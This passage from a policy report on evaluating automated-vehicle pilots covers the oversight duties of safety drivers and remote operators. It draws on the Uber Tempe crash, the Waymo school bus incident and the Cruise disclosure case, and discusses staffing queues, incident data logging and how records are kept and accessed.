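Researchers should ask drivers about particular events. George and colleagues suspect that averaging their results over whole drives hid the moments that shaped people's judgements, such as an unexpected push on the wheel. At the next safe stop after an intervention, a researcher could ask what the driver had expected the car to do, when they realised it would do something else, and whether they thought it was their job to act. The driver should answer before seeing the recording. The researcher should also ask about some uneventful moments, chosen at random.

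Drivers should take the test of understanding away from traffic and before the drives it will help to explain. The paused video clips proposed for scoring tracing would work here. If drivers took the test only after a memorable failure, a good answer might show what they had just learned from it, not what they knew when it happened.

These three kinds of evidence will sometimes disagree, and the disagreements can be more informative than an average:

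| What the driver did | What the driver reported | Test of understanding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error late | Felt in control | Predicted few errors | Overconfidence |
| Corrected an error promptly | Felt little control | Predicted most errors | A capable driver with a car that is hard to override |
| Did not correct an error | Noticed nothing | Predicted most errors | A lapse of attention |
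| Corrected an error promptly | Felt in control | Predicted few errors | Fast reflexes or luck |

The remedy depends on the explanation. Training may help an overconfident driver, but it will do little for one whose steering wheel resists too strongly. The researchers should look for patterns over many events before drawing conclusions about a driver, because a single event proves little.

Neither Delft team matched drivers' reports with vehicle data on public roads. Suryana and colleagues recommend adding telemetry to drivers' accounts. A pilot could do this with the professional supervisors already in its cars, whose training and working conditions differ from those of students and private owners. It could then check whether late reactions go with a stronger sense of control outside the simulator. If they do, the organisers should not treat a driver's confidence as evidence that the driver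 is ready to work with less support.

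## What must be shown about safety drivers and remote operators?

A company running a pilot can give its safety drivers less support, or take them out of the car and rely on remote staff. Either change alters what the remaining people can see and do, so evidence about one arrangement may not apply to the next. The table separates three jobs that companies and journalists often treat as the same.

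| Job | What the person sees | What the person can do | What the person can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road, directly and all the time | Steer, brake or accelerate at any moment | Watching and intervening in time, if the job allows them to stay alert |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and a question, usually only after the vehicle asks | Answer the question; suggest or approve a path | A correct answer, given the images and the time available |
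| Remote driver | Video that arrives after a short delay | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance | The driving, within the limits of the connection |

A job title does not always show whether someone can drive a vehicle remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise a truck, and five of the others also said that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla wrote that its "remote assistance operators" may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, which makes them remote drivers while they do so. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though it said that nobody had used the tool outside training. A pilot should classify its staff by the most powerful action they can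 take.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The 2018 crash in Tempe shows how a company can make a safety driver responsible while giving her little help in meeting that responsibility. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

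| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, but takes her for a vehicle | Still looking down |
| About 2 | Takes her for a bicycle in the next lane | Last chance to stop the car by braking hard; still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking and gives no alert | Still looking down |
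| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing there. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber deliberately included the one-second pause before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it counted on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

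The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and they identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

She did have much of what the tracing condition requires. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including practice on a closed course at spotting dummies that stepped into the road, and she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The investigators ruled out inexperience and poor knowledge of the system as factors. She might well have passed a written test on what the software could and could not do.

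Uber had removed several safeguards that might have caught the operator's mistakes. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. The remaining operator had to watch the traffic and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber's software also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

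Supervision was weak too. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, although Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The safety driver was still wrong to stream a show at the wheel. She had a clear view, working controls and the authority to brake. But Uber relied mainly on her to catch the software's errors, after removing most of the safeguards against her own. Another pilot program could repeat Uber's mistake even if its driver never touches a phone, because a driver can simply stop paying attention.

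When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. These are sensible minimum conditions for a pilot with safety drivers. Nobody can tell from Uber's later record which of these measures helped most, because the company introduced them together and also restricted testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

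### Attention and skill

The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People also detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, which fits the Tesla drivers' accounts of being less attentive with the more dependable Autopilot.

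Safety drivers who coped well with an early version of the software may miss a larger share of errors in a better one, because they get bored when errors are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a car makes 10 dangerous errors per 1,000 hours and its driver misses 10% of them, so one gets through. If an update cuts the errors to 2 but the bored driver misses half, one still gets through. Retests after an update should therefore include errors that occur only rarely.

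Checking recordings at random would help supervisors catch plain misconduct. If a driver uses a phone on one drive in ten, a supervisor who reviews 22 randomly chosen drives has about a 90% chance of catching at least one case (1 − 0.9^22). Inattention is harder to find because a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

Safety drivers' skill is a separate concern from their attention. Attention can lapse within minutes, while the ability to take over a moving car and steer it out of trouble would fade over months without practice. In Atlantico's *Les «conducteurs de sécurité» à bord des robotaxis Uber* (2026), Gareth Evans-Jones, a philosopher at Bangor University, warned that London's safety drivers could lose their skills if they only observe. He published this prediction the day after the Uber and Wayve service opened, too early to draw on those drivers' experience.

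The London companies could test the prediction cheaply by giving every safety driver the same test of manual driving and sudden takeovers before the first shift and every few months afterwards. They would also need to give it to a group of ordinary private-hire drivers at the same times, because people improve at a test by repeating it. If the safety drivers fell behind this group, the companies could schedule regular manual driving for them.

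### What can go wrong at a distance

Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, uses "remote facilitators" to mean both remote assistants and remote drivers, because both can affect how a vehicle moves. In the abstract of his essay *Backroom Drivers*, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), he describes their work as safety-critical and says the main risks are connection delays or dropouts, surges in requests, misread scenes and fatigue. He wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks before they cause harm, but to leave companies some freedom in how they manage those risks.

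Delay has attracted the most political attention. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compared the companies' answers and found average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 metres at 30 mph and about 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph.

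For remote assistance, such delays probably matter much less. Motional told the senator that its vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they get help, and the companies say the software checks any advice against its current surroundings. Markey's staff criticise Waymo because messages to or from its agents in the Philippines take 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. But an agent needs seconds to understand a street scene, so the extra tenth of a second adds little, and waiting for a free agent could add far more.

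A lost connection is more serious because the vehicle gets no advice at all. The companies say their vehicles would then pull over or come to a safe stop on their own. Markey's staff point out that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place without guidance. This objection is fair, particularly when the vehicle asked for help because it did not know how to proceed.

A well-documented case of a misread scene occurred in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has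 not yet determined the probable cause.

The agent was in Michigan, so the use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the error. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the error was not unique to Waymo. But Waymo's car had behaved correctly until the agent gave it false information. The companies had all assured the senator that their vehicles would not act on unsafe advice. That assurance is weakest when the vehicle cannot judge the advice, as is presumably the case when it requests help determining whether a bus's signals are active.

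People disagree about who should answer for such a mistake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* describes remote assistants as people who respond to specific requests and do not continuously monitor vehicles. But Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car could count as level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it waits for help, and then return to level 4.

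The level 2 label fits poorly, because an agent who answers one question cannot supervise the car as a level 2 driver must. Koopman makes a broader and more persuasive complaint in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, that company letters put the computer in charge in a way that implies the remote person has no responsibility for safety. The Austin agent was not driving, but the agent's answer about a bus's signals plainly affected the safety of the children boarding it. A pilot could hold agents responsible for their answers, and the company responsible for the question's wording, the image quality and the time pressure.

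Remote staff also have duties after a crash. When a Waymo car braked but still hit a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries. Such an agent needs to know local emergency procedures as well as how to read a camera image.

### When many vehicles ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

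Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Asking for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car at one broken light, but during the outage requests spiked across the city and created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion on streets that were already overloaded.

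Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's account mostly supports him, since the cars could cross dark junctions. But engineers had decided when the cars should ask for confirmation, so the software helped create more requests than staff could handle. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed that remote operation of robotaxis needs regulation.

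More staff might not have been enough to clear the streets. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have had to move first. That is difficult to coordinate if each agent sees only one car and one question. Someone needs to see the whole fleet and have the authority to decide which car moves first.

Cars were stranded in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026. Waymo said that their batteries had run out in heavy traffic around the holiday celebrations, and tow trucks removed several of them, as Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026) reported. A remote assistant cannot move a car with a flat battery. Unlike the power cut, the holiday fell on a known date, so a company could have kept cars out of the area or called them back while they still had charge.

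Passengers can also cause a surge in requests. During the Labour Day holiday in 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Pony.ai completed about 3,000 trips over four nights, collecting crowds leaving concerts in Guangzhou. Many passengers had never used a robotaxi and pressed the customer service button to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change their destination, according to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. If the same people handle requests from passengers and vehicles, a pilot has to count both.

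### What the companies disclose

The letters to Senator Markey, together with later answers to his staff, give the best public comparison of remote operations in the United States.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Number of staff | One-way delay | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | About 70 on duty at a time | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | About 9 hours |
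| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor (Michigan) | "Relatively small" | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not disclosed | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | United States | Not disclosed | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
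| Zoox | United States | Not disclosed | Worst case 333 ms | Not disclosed |

The location of remote assistants has become a selling point. In August 2026 the trucking company Bot Auto also committed to using assistants based in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*). All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles need assistants, which is harder to disclose than where the assistants work.

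Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would be misleading because its software resolves the vast majority before an agent replies. This is a good reason to publish more than one number. A company could report how many requests its vehicles make, how many are still unresolved when an agent replies, and how many replies change what the vehicle does.

Waymo also treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. With about 70 agents on duty and a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, there are at least 43 cars per agent, though not every car is on the road at once. If the number on duty stays near 70, Waymo's more than 400,000 trips a week come to about 34 per agent per hour, so agents can spend at most about 106 seconds on each trip on average. These averages don't show the workload at difficult times, such as a Saturday evening when the traffic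 lights are out.

The figure for response time has the same weakness. Waymo told the senator that the average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds", but gave no figure for the slowest answers.

### How many operators are enough?

A small invented service shows why the slowest answers matter. It has 100 vehicles, each of which asks for help once an hour on average, and an operator needs 90 seconds on average to deal with a request. The load is

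a = 100 × 90 / 3,600 = 2.5.

On average, then, 2.5 operators are busy. Three could just about keep up, but requests arrive at uneven intervals, so some would wait a long time.

The standard way to estimate the wait is the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish telephone engineer. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly in a particular way (an exponential distribution), that any free operator can take any request in order of arrival, and that no request lapses while it waits. With c operators, the share of requests that have to wait is

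P = A / (A + Σ a^k/k!), where A = (a^c/c!) · c/(c − a)

and the sum runs from k = 0 to c − 1. For four operators, A is 4.34 and the sum is 9.23, so P is 0.32. The mean wait over all requests, including those answered at once, is P × 90/(c − a), or about 19 seconds. The chance of waiting longer than t seconds is P · e^(−(c − a)t/90).

| Operators | Requests that wait | Mean wait over all requests | One request in 100 waits longer than |
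|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 126 seconds | 12 minutes 45 seconds |
| 4 | 32% | 19 seconds | 3 minutes 28 seconds |
| 5 | 13% | 5 seconds | 1 minute 32 seconds |
| 6 | 5% | 1 second | 40 seconds |

With four operators, the company could accurately report an average wait of less than 20 seconds. But at 100 requests an hour, about one vehicle an hour would wait roughly three and a half minutes or more, possibly while stopped across a tram line.

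If a power cut made each moving vehicle ask for help ten times an hour, the load would rise to 25, and four operators could handle only 160 of the 1,000 requests arriving each hour. Erlang C gives no finite wait at this load because its queue would grow without limit. In practice the size of the fleet limits the queue, since a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. If every vehicle stood still until somebody answered, about two-thirds of the fleet would be stationary within ten minutes. The system would settle with 84 vehicles stopped, 16 moving and a typical wait of half an hour.

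About 29 operators would bring the share of requests that wait back down to roughly a third. No company will keep 25 extra operators on duty in case the traffic lights fail. A company could instead call in trained reserves, take vehicles off the road early, or let the software cross the affected junctions without sending a request. The last option shortens the queue by removing a check that engineers once thought worth having, so the company should have to show that the cars can cross safely without it.

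The example is simple, and it overstates the queue in some ways and understates it in others. Requests that resolve themselves would shorten the queue. Restricting difficult questions to specially certified staff, as Waymo does, would lengthen it because a free operator might not be allowed to help. Handling times would probably rise in an emergency, when scenes are confusing and the obvious answer may be wrong. The most doubtful assumption is that requests arrive independently, because a blackout or a street party causes many vehicles to send requests at once. A pilot should therefore replace the invented numbers with its own records and test unusual days separately.

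### What a pilot should demonstrate

First, safety drivers and remote assistants have to intervene correctly. Examiners can test safety drivers with planted errors on a closed track, as already proposed for scoring tracing. They could test remote assistants by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work, including some in which a lorry partly hides a bus's lights. They should count wrong instructions to wait separately from wrong instructions to pass, because waiting needlessly for a parked bus delays the car by a minute, while passing a bus that is loading children could kill someone.

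A pilot should measure response times from when the vehicle requests help until it acts on the answer. It should publish the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the longest wait, and include requests that nobody answered. It should also break the figures down by hour and place, because overall figures can hide slow responses at rush hour.

Organisers could test a surge by sending simulated requests to the real operations centre without warning staff, while a separate team looks after the vehicles on the road. Wansley proposes similar emergency simulations, along with adversarial audits, in which auditors would presumably try to make the system fail. Ordinary audits are not enough. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice, but the backlog in San Francisco still happened that December. The simulation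 should last long enough to show when managers stop sending vehicles out. It should also test what Wansley calls emergency geofencing, which would keep vehicles out of the affected area.

The organisers should also test what a vehicle does when its remote operator doesn't respond. On a closed course, they could cut the connection or have the operator withhold a reply while the vehicle is in a narrow street, at a junction and in front of an approaching fire engine. A vehicle should not pass just by stopping, since a stationary car can block an ambulance. If it cannot clear the road by itself, the pilot needs a field crew, and the organisers should measure how long that crew takes to arrive.

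Finally, staff need the authority to refuse or to stop. A tired safety driver should be able to end a shift without losing pay, and a remote assistant should be able to reply "I can't tell", which should leave the vehicle where it is or send the question to someone more senior. Performance targets can undermine this authority. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness and immediately withdraws their certification for mistakes. This may encourage care, but it could also discourage agents from admitting doubt. Examiners could test agents on some scenes that nobody could judge from the images and check whether they say so.

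Someone on duty must also be able to halt the whole fleet or withdraw it from a district. The organisers should test that authority with an unannounced drill, preferably at night or on a public holiday, when the person who normally makes the decision is likely to be at home.

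## What records would an investigator need after an incident?

After a crash, an investigator depends on the records kept by the vehicle, the companies and the authorities. The investigator first does a *technical trace* to determine which component or person did what, and when, and then a *moral trace* to determine what those people understood and whether they could have acted otherwise.

In the Austin school bus case, a log can show that the remote assistant answered "No" and that the car then drove past the bus. An investigator would have to ask the assistant whether they could make out the bus's lights in the image and whether they knew the car would rely on the answer, because the log cannot show either. The investigator would still need the log to know which assistant to ask and about which moment.

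### What existing recorders keep

Many cars already carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data about a crash. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that sets vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries, requires the recorder to save data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It must also save data when an airbag fires or a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, is activated. The memory holds at least three events. The regulation leaves out the date, time, location and any information about the driver, and the data include no sound or video.

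*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a study for the British transport department, points out that hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger a recorder built for hard impacts. In a city, these are the crashes that matter most. Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 20 km/h hits an oncoming cyclist who is riding at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. If they move together after the impact, the car slows by only about 1.5 km/h (90 × 35 / 2,090).

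Automated vehicles therefore need a second device, the data storage system for automated driving, which logs time-stamped events whether or not there is a crash. The table compares the requirements in UN Regulation 157 (UNECE), which covers level 3 systems on motorways, with those in the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex).

| Does the log have to include... | UN Regulation 157 | EU rules, 2022 text |
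|---|---|---|
| Switching the system on and off? | Yes, including which control the driver used to override it | Yes |
| Takeover requests to a driver? | Yes, with the reason | Not listed |
| Requests to remote staff and their replies? | Not listed | Yes |
| Date and time? | Yes, to within a second | Yes, to within a second |
| Location? | Not listed | Yes |
| Software version? | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission amended the EU rules in March 2026. In June, governments also approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, including UN Regulation 185, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, the storage system should also store continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction proposed in April, would require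 camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

These logs are good at showing whether the automated system was driving. In Britain, that can settle who is legally liable. Chen and Hynd explain that the company authorised to put the system on the road, rather than the user, would be liable for the crash. But the UN working party agreed in 2022 that liability was not the storage system's main purpose, according to UNECE's *UN R157* (2022). The storage system is mainly meant to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, and it was not designed to record what people understood.

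### What the logs leave out

Remote advice is the most obvious gap. The new UN regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a summary of a proposed revision on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. The proposal asks for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. The EU's list covers requests and replies but does not explicitly require the log to keep the wording of the question, the image on the assistant's screen or a code identifying the assistant, so an investigator could learn that someone replied but not what they were replying to.

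Software versions are better covered, but a version number only identifies the software. To find out why it behaves differently from the previous version, an investigator needs the release notes, the test results and the names of the people who approved the change.

A vehicle's log doesn't record design decisions. The EU rules require manufacturers to document the system's functions, limits and safety measures for the approval authority, and to give evidence of how they developed its logic. A manufacturer could comply without recording who chose a particular setting, what alternatives they rejected or who objected. A pilot should document choices like Uber's decision to hold back emergency braking for one second at the time they are made. A short entry would be enough, giving the date, the decision, who made it, the evidence they had seen and any dissent.

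### One crash, traced backwards

A hypothetical crash shows how these records fit together. On a wet November evening, a driverless car stops behind a parked van and sends a remote assistant a request to pass it. The assistant approves. The car crosses the centre line and hits an oncoming cyclist, who breaks her wrist. The investigator starts with the manoeuvre and works back through the events that led to it.

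| Step | What the record shows | Who holds it | Whom to question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Vehicle log: the car, driving itself, crossed the line 8 seconds before impact | Operator | Head of route and manoeuvre planning |
| Sensor data | Images and detections: the software took the cyclist's lamp for a reflection until half a second before impact | Manufacturer | Head of perception software |
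| Software version | Release notes: an update six days earlier made the car ignore more faint lights, to reduce needless stops | Manufacturer | Manager who approved the release |
| Remote message | Request, image and reply: the assistant approved the pass 12 seconds before impact | Remote operations contractor | The assistant; the designer of the question |
| Staffing | Roster and queue log: four assistants were on duty instead of the planned six, and this one had worked five hours without a break | Contractor | Operations manager |
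| Operating area | Application and permit: the street was approved in September for use by day and night | Operator and licensing authority | Manager who applied; official who approved |
| Safety argument | Safety case: remote assistants will spot oncoming cyclists; every supporting test took place in daylight | Manufacturer, with a copy at the authority | Safety director who signed it |

An investigator who had only the vehicle's log might not look beyond the assistant, since she gave the last human approval. Even the proposed camera requirement would not capture what she saw when she replied, because the images would start 7 seconds before impact, 5 seconds after her reply. The contractor would have to keep its own copy of what she saw. If that copy shows a dark, rain-streaked lane with a faint point of light, the investigator can ask whether anyone could have answered correctly in the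 time she had.

The people involved earlier knew different things. The release manager knew that the update would ignore more faint lights, but relied on assistants to notice cyclists. The operations manager had cut the shift to four because the update was supposed to reduce requests, but nobody had told her that it also made each answer more important. The official had read the safety case but not the individual test reports.

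Suppose the investigator then finds an email in which a test engineer warned the safety director that nobody had tested the assistants after dark. The director replied that the tests could wait until spring, and signed off. He understood the weakness, knew that judging it was his job, and could have limited the service to daylight. The investigator can therefore trace moral responsibility to him more convincingly than to the assistant. If someone had deleted the email, he would appear to have relied on somebody else, as the others had.

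Results from the earlier tests and interviews in the evaluation cascade would help, since they show what each person understood before anyone had a reason to change their account. The investigator should also check that the clocks used to timestamp the records agree. Two clocks that are each accurate to within a second can put events less than two seconds apart in the wrong order. The records might then show the car moving before the assistant replied, when it had in fact waited for her.

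### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Good records are of little use if the people who need them don't see them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too. Cruise later said that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her with it.

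A simple event log might have made this look like correct behaviour. It could have shown that the car detected a collision and then manoeuvred to reach a safe stopping place, which is what a car should often do after a minor side impact. An investigator would have needed the sensor data or the video to see that the manoeuvre caused a second harm.

Cruise had the video when it briefed officials on 3 October. It later commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with the authorities, and filed the report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the briefings. Some of them took part in the briefings, where they planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", assuming that officials would ask about anything important.

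In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company was preoccupied with correcting reports that its car had caused the initial collision. It sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, within hours. Employees said they had also shown it to the city's police, fire and transport departments without technical problems and discussed the dragging with them.

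California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave a different account, saying that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash and had not disclosed the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. NHTSA and the state's Public Utilities Commission also complained that Cruise had not volunteered the full details.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging by playing the video. This finding deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and its lawyers did not interview the regulators, although they reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. A forensic review could not determine which video the department had seen. Access logs showed who had opened the incident database but not whether they had looked at the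 photographs that revealed the dragging. The lawyers still criticized Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure, as quoted in Fortune (2024).

Whether or not anyone meant to hide the dragging, information about it did not get from the people who knew to the people who had the power to act. A pilot can guard against this with little effort. The company should send officials the original video file instead of sharing a screen, along with a written account of every movement the vehicle made and every injury the company knows of. It should also keep a list of what it sent, to whom and when, so that a dispute over which video an official saw takes minutes to settle.

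### What companies have to report

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or level 2 driver assistance. Its current version took effect on 16 June 2025. According to NHTSA, companies must report a crash that meets the stricter criteria within five calendar days of learning of it, and they report other crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems monthly.

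The American order gives investigators a starting point, but it applies only to crashes. A pilot that copied it would miss the Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin without hitting anyone, and the cars that blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut, which could have delayed an ambulance without touching it.

The reports can also be wrong about who was driving. Under earlier versions of the order, NHTSA found that companies had sometimes classified level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. Such a mistake misstates whether a human was supposed to be watching the road. NHTSA's published charts use the latest version of each report, which is sensible for statistics, but an investigator should also ask for the earlier versions because the corrections can show when a company learned something.

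The new global rules are broader. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that manufacturers would have to monitor their systems in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to report "critical and significant occurrences". These could include a near miss or a failed request for help, depending on how each country applies the terms. The rules do not automatically change American law.

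None of these duties, as described, requires a company to report what its staff understood or who approved the decisions behind an incident. A regulator probably doesn't need that information for every minor scrape, but a pilot could require it for any injury, any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and any case in which a vehicle acted on wrong remote advice. The company should send a first report within a day, stating what is still unknown, and could send a fuller one after checking its records.

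### Keeping the records intact

Storage systems overwrite their oldest entries when they are full. The EU rules recommend room for 2,500 time stamps, intended to cover six months at about 14 a day. A driverless taxi that works 20 hours a day and asks for help once an hour would create 40 entries a day from requests and replies alone, filling the memory in about two months. If someone complains in the spring about a ride in November, the log might already be overwritten.

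CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requiring excessive or non-essential data would inflate cloud storage costs. This is a fair objection to storing everything from millions of cars, but a much weaker one for a pilot with 15. A reasonable compromise would be to keep event logs and remote messages for the whole pilot and some years afterwards, and to keep full sensor data only for the periods around incidents and requests for help, and for a random sample of ordinary driving.

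The company should copy the data off the vehicle soon after any incident, because a copy stored elsewhere would survive if the vehicle burned. UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the UN group on recorders had not settled the question of fire-resistant storage as of February 2026.

Both sets of rules in the table require protection against manipulation, such as erasing data. That protects the device in the car, but most of the records in the invented crash sit on company servers. A *hash chain* can make changes to those visible. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short code, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. For each new record r_n, the company calculates

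h_n = H(r_n, h_(n−1)),

so each code depends on the record and on the code before it. If someone later alters the roster for 12 November, that day's code changes, and so does every code after it. The company would send the latest code each evening to an outside body, which could check the records later without having seen any of them in the meantime.

The method can prove that nobody has changed a record since a certain evening, but it cannot detect a false entry made that afternoon or an email that the company never added to the chain. Automatic logging and consecutive numbering would reduce both problems, and interviews might expose some of the remaining false entries and omissions.

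### Access, secrecy and privacy

An independent investigator must be able to interpret the data as well as obtain them. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* recommends that data stored on or off the vehicle be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. Sidley adds that manufacturers would have to supply information to help interpret the data. But a list of detected objects may mean little to anyone who cannot run the software that produced it. The pilot's terms should let investigators require the company to replay the incident in their presence, both with the original software version and with changes the investigators choose.

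Companies have legitimate secrets, including the design of their software. The EU rules let a manufacturer keep its confidential safety analysis in-house as long as the authority can inspect it, for example at the company's offices. The manufacturer must preserve the analysis for ten years after it stops making the vehicle type. But the rules provide for inspection "at the time of" approval, which leaves some doubt about access after a crash. A pilot permit should make clear that investigators have that access. They could read the material on site and publish their findings without the confidential technical details. A company should not be able to use secrecy to hide who approved a decision.

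Legal privilege can also keep records from investigators. The Quinn Emanuel report was labeled "Privileged and Confidential" on every page, and the public could read it because Cruise chose to release it. Before a pilot starts, the company should agree to hand over the facts from any internal investigation, even if its lawyers' advice stays private.

Privacy rules can also hinder tracing. When someone retrieves the automated-driving log together with the crash recorder's data, EU rules require the removal of the date, the clock time and anything that identifies the vehicle or its user, leaving only the time between each event and the crash. This protects the owner of a private car but makes the car's log harder to match with a message on a remote operator's server. Investigators of a serious incident therefore need lawful access to the complete log.

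Investigators do not need all the personal data a pilot could collect. Passengers' home addresses and conversations will rarely explain why a car crossed a line, so the company could delete cabin recordings after a few days unless there has been an incident. It could also replace the names of remote staff with codes and have someone outside the management chain keep the list that matches codes to names. A researcher studying workload would then see that assistant 14 had worked five hours without a break, but only an investigator could learn who that was.

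Staff also need protection from their employer. If managers can search the records for reasons to discipline people, assistants will be less willing to write that an image was unclear, and engineers will stop putting warnings in emails. The pilot should limit managers' use of these records to safety and serious misconduct, and tell staff before they start who can read what they write.

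## How should a pilot be designed, and how large must it be?

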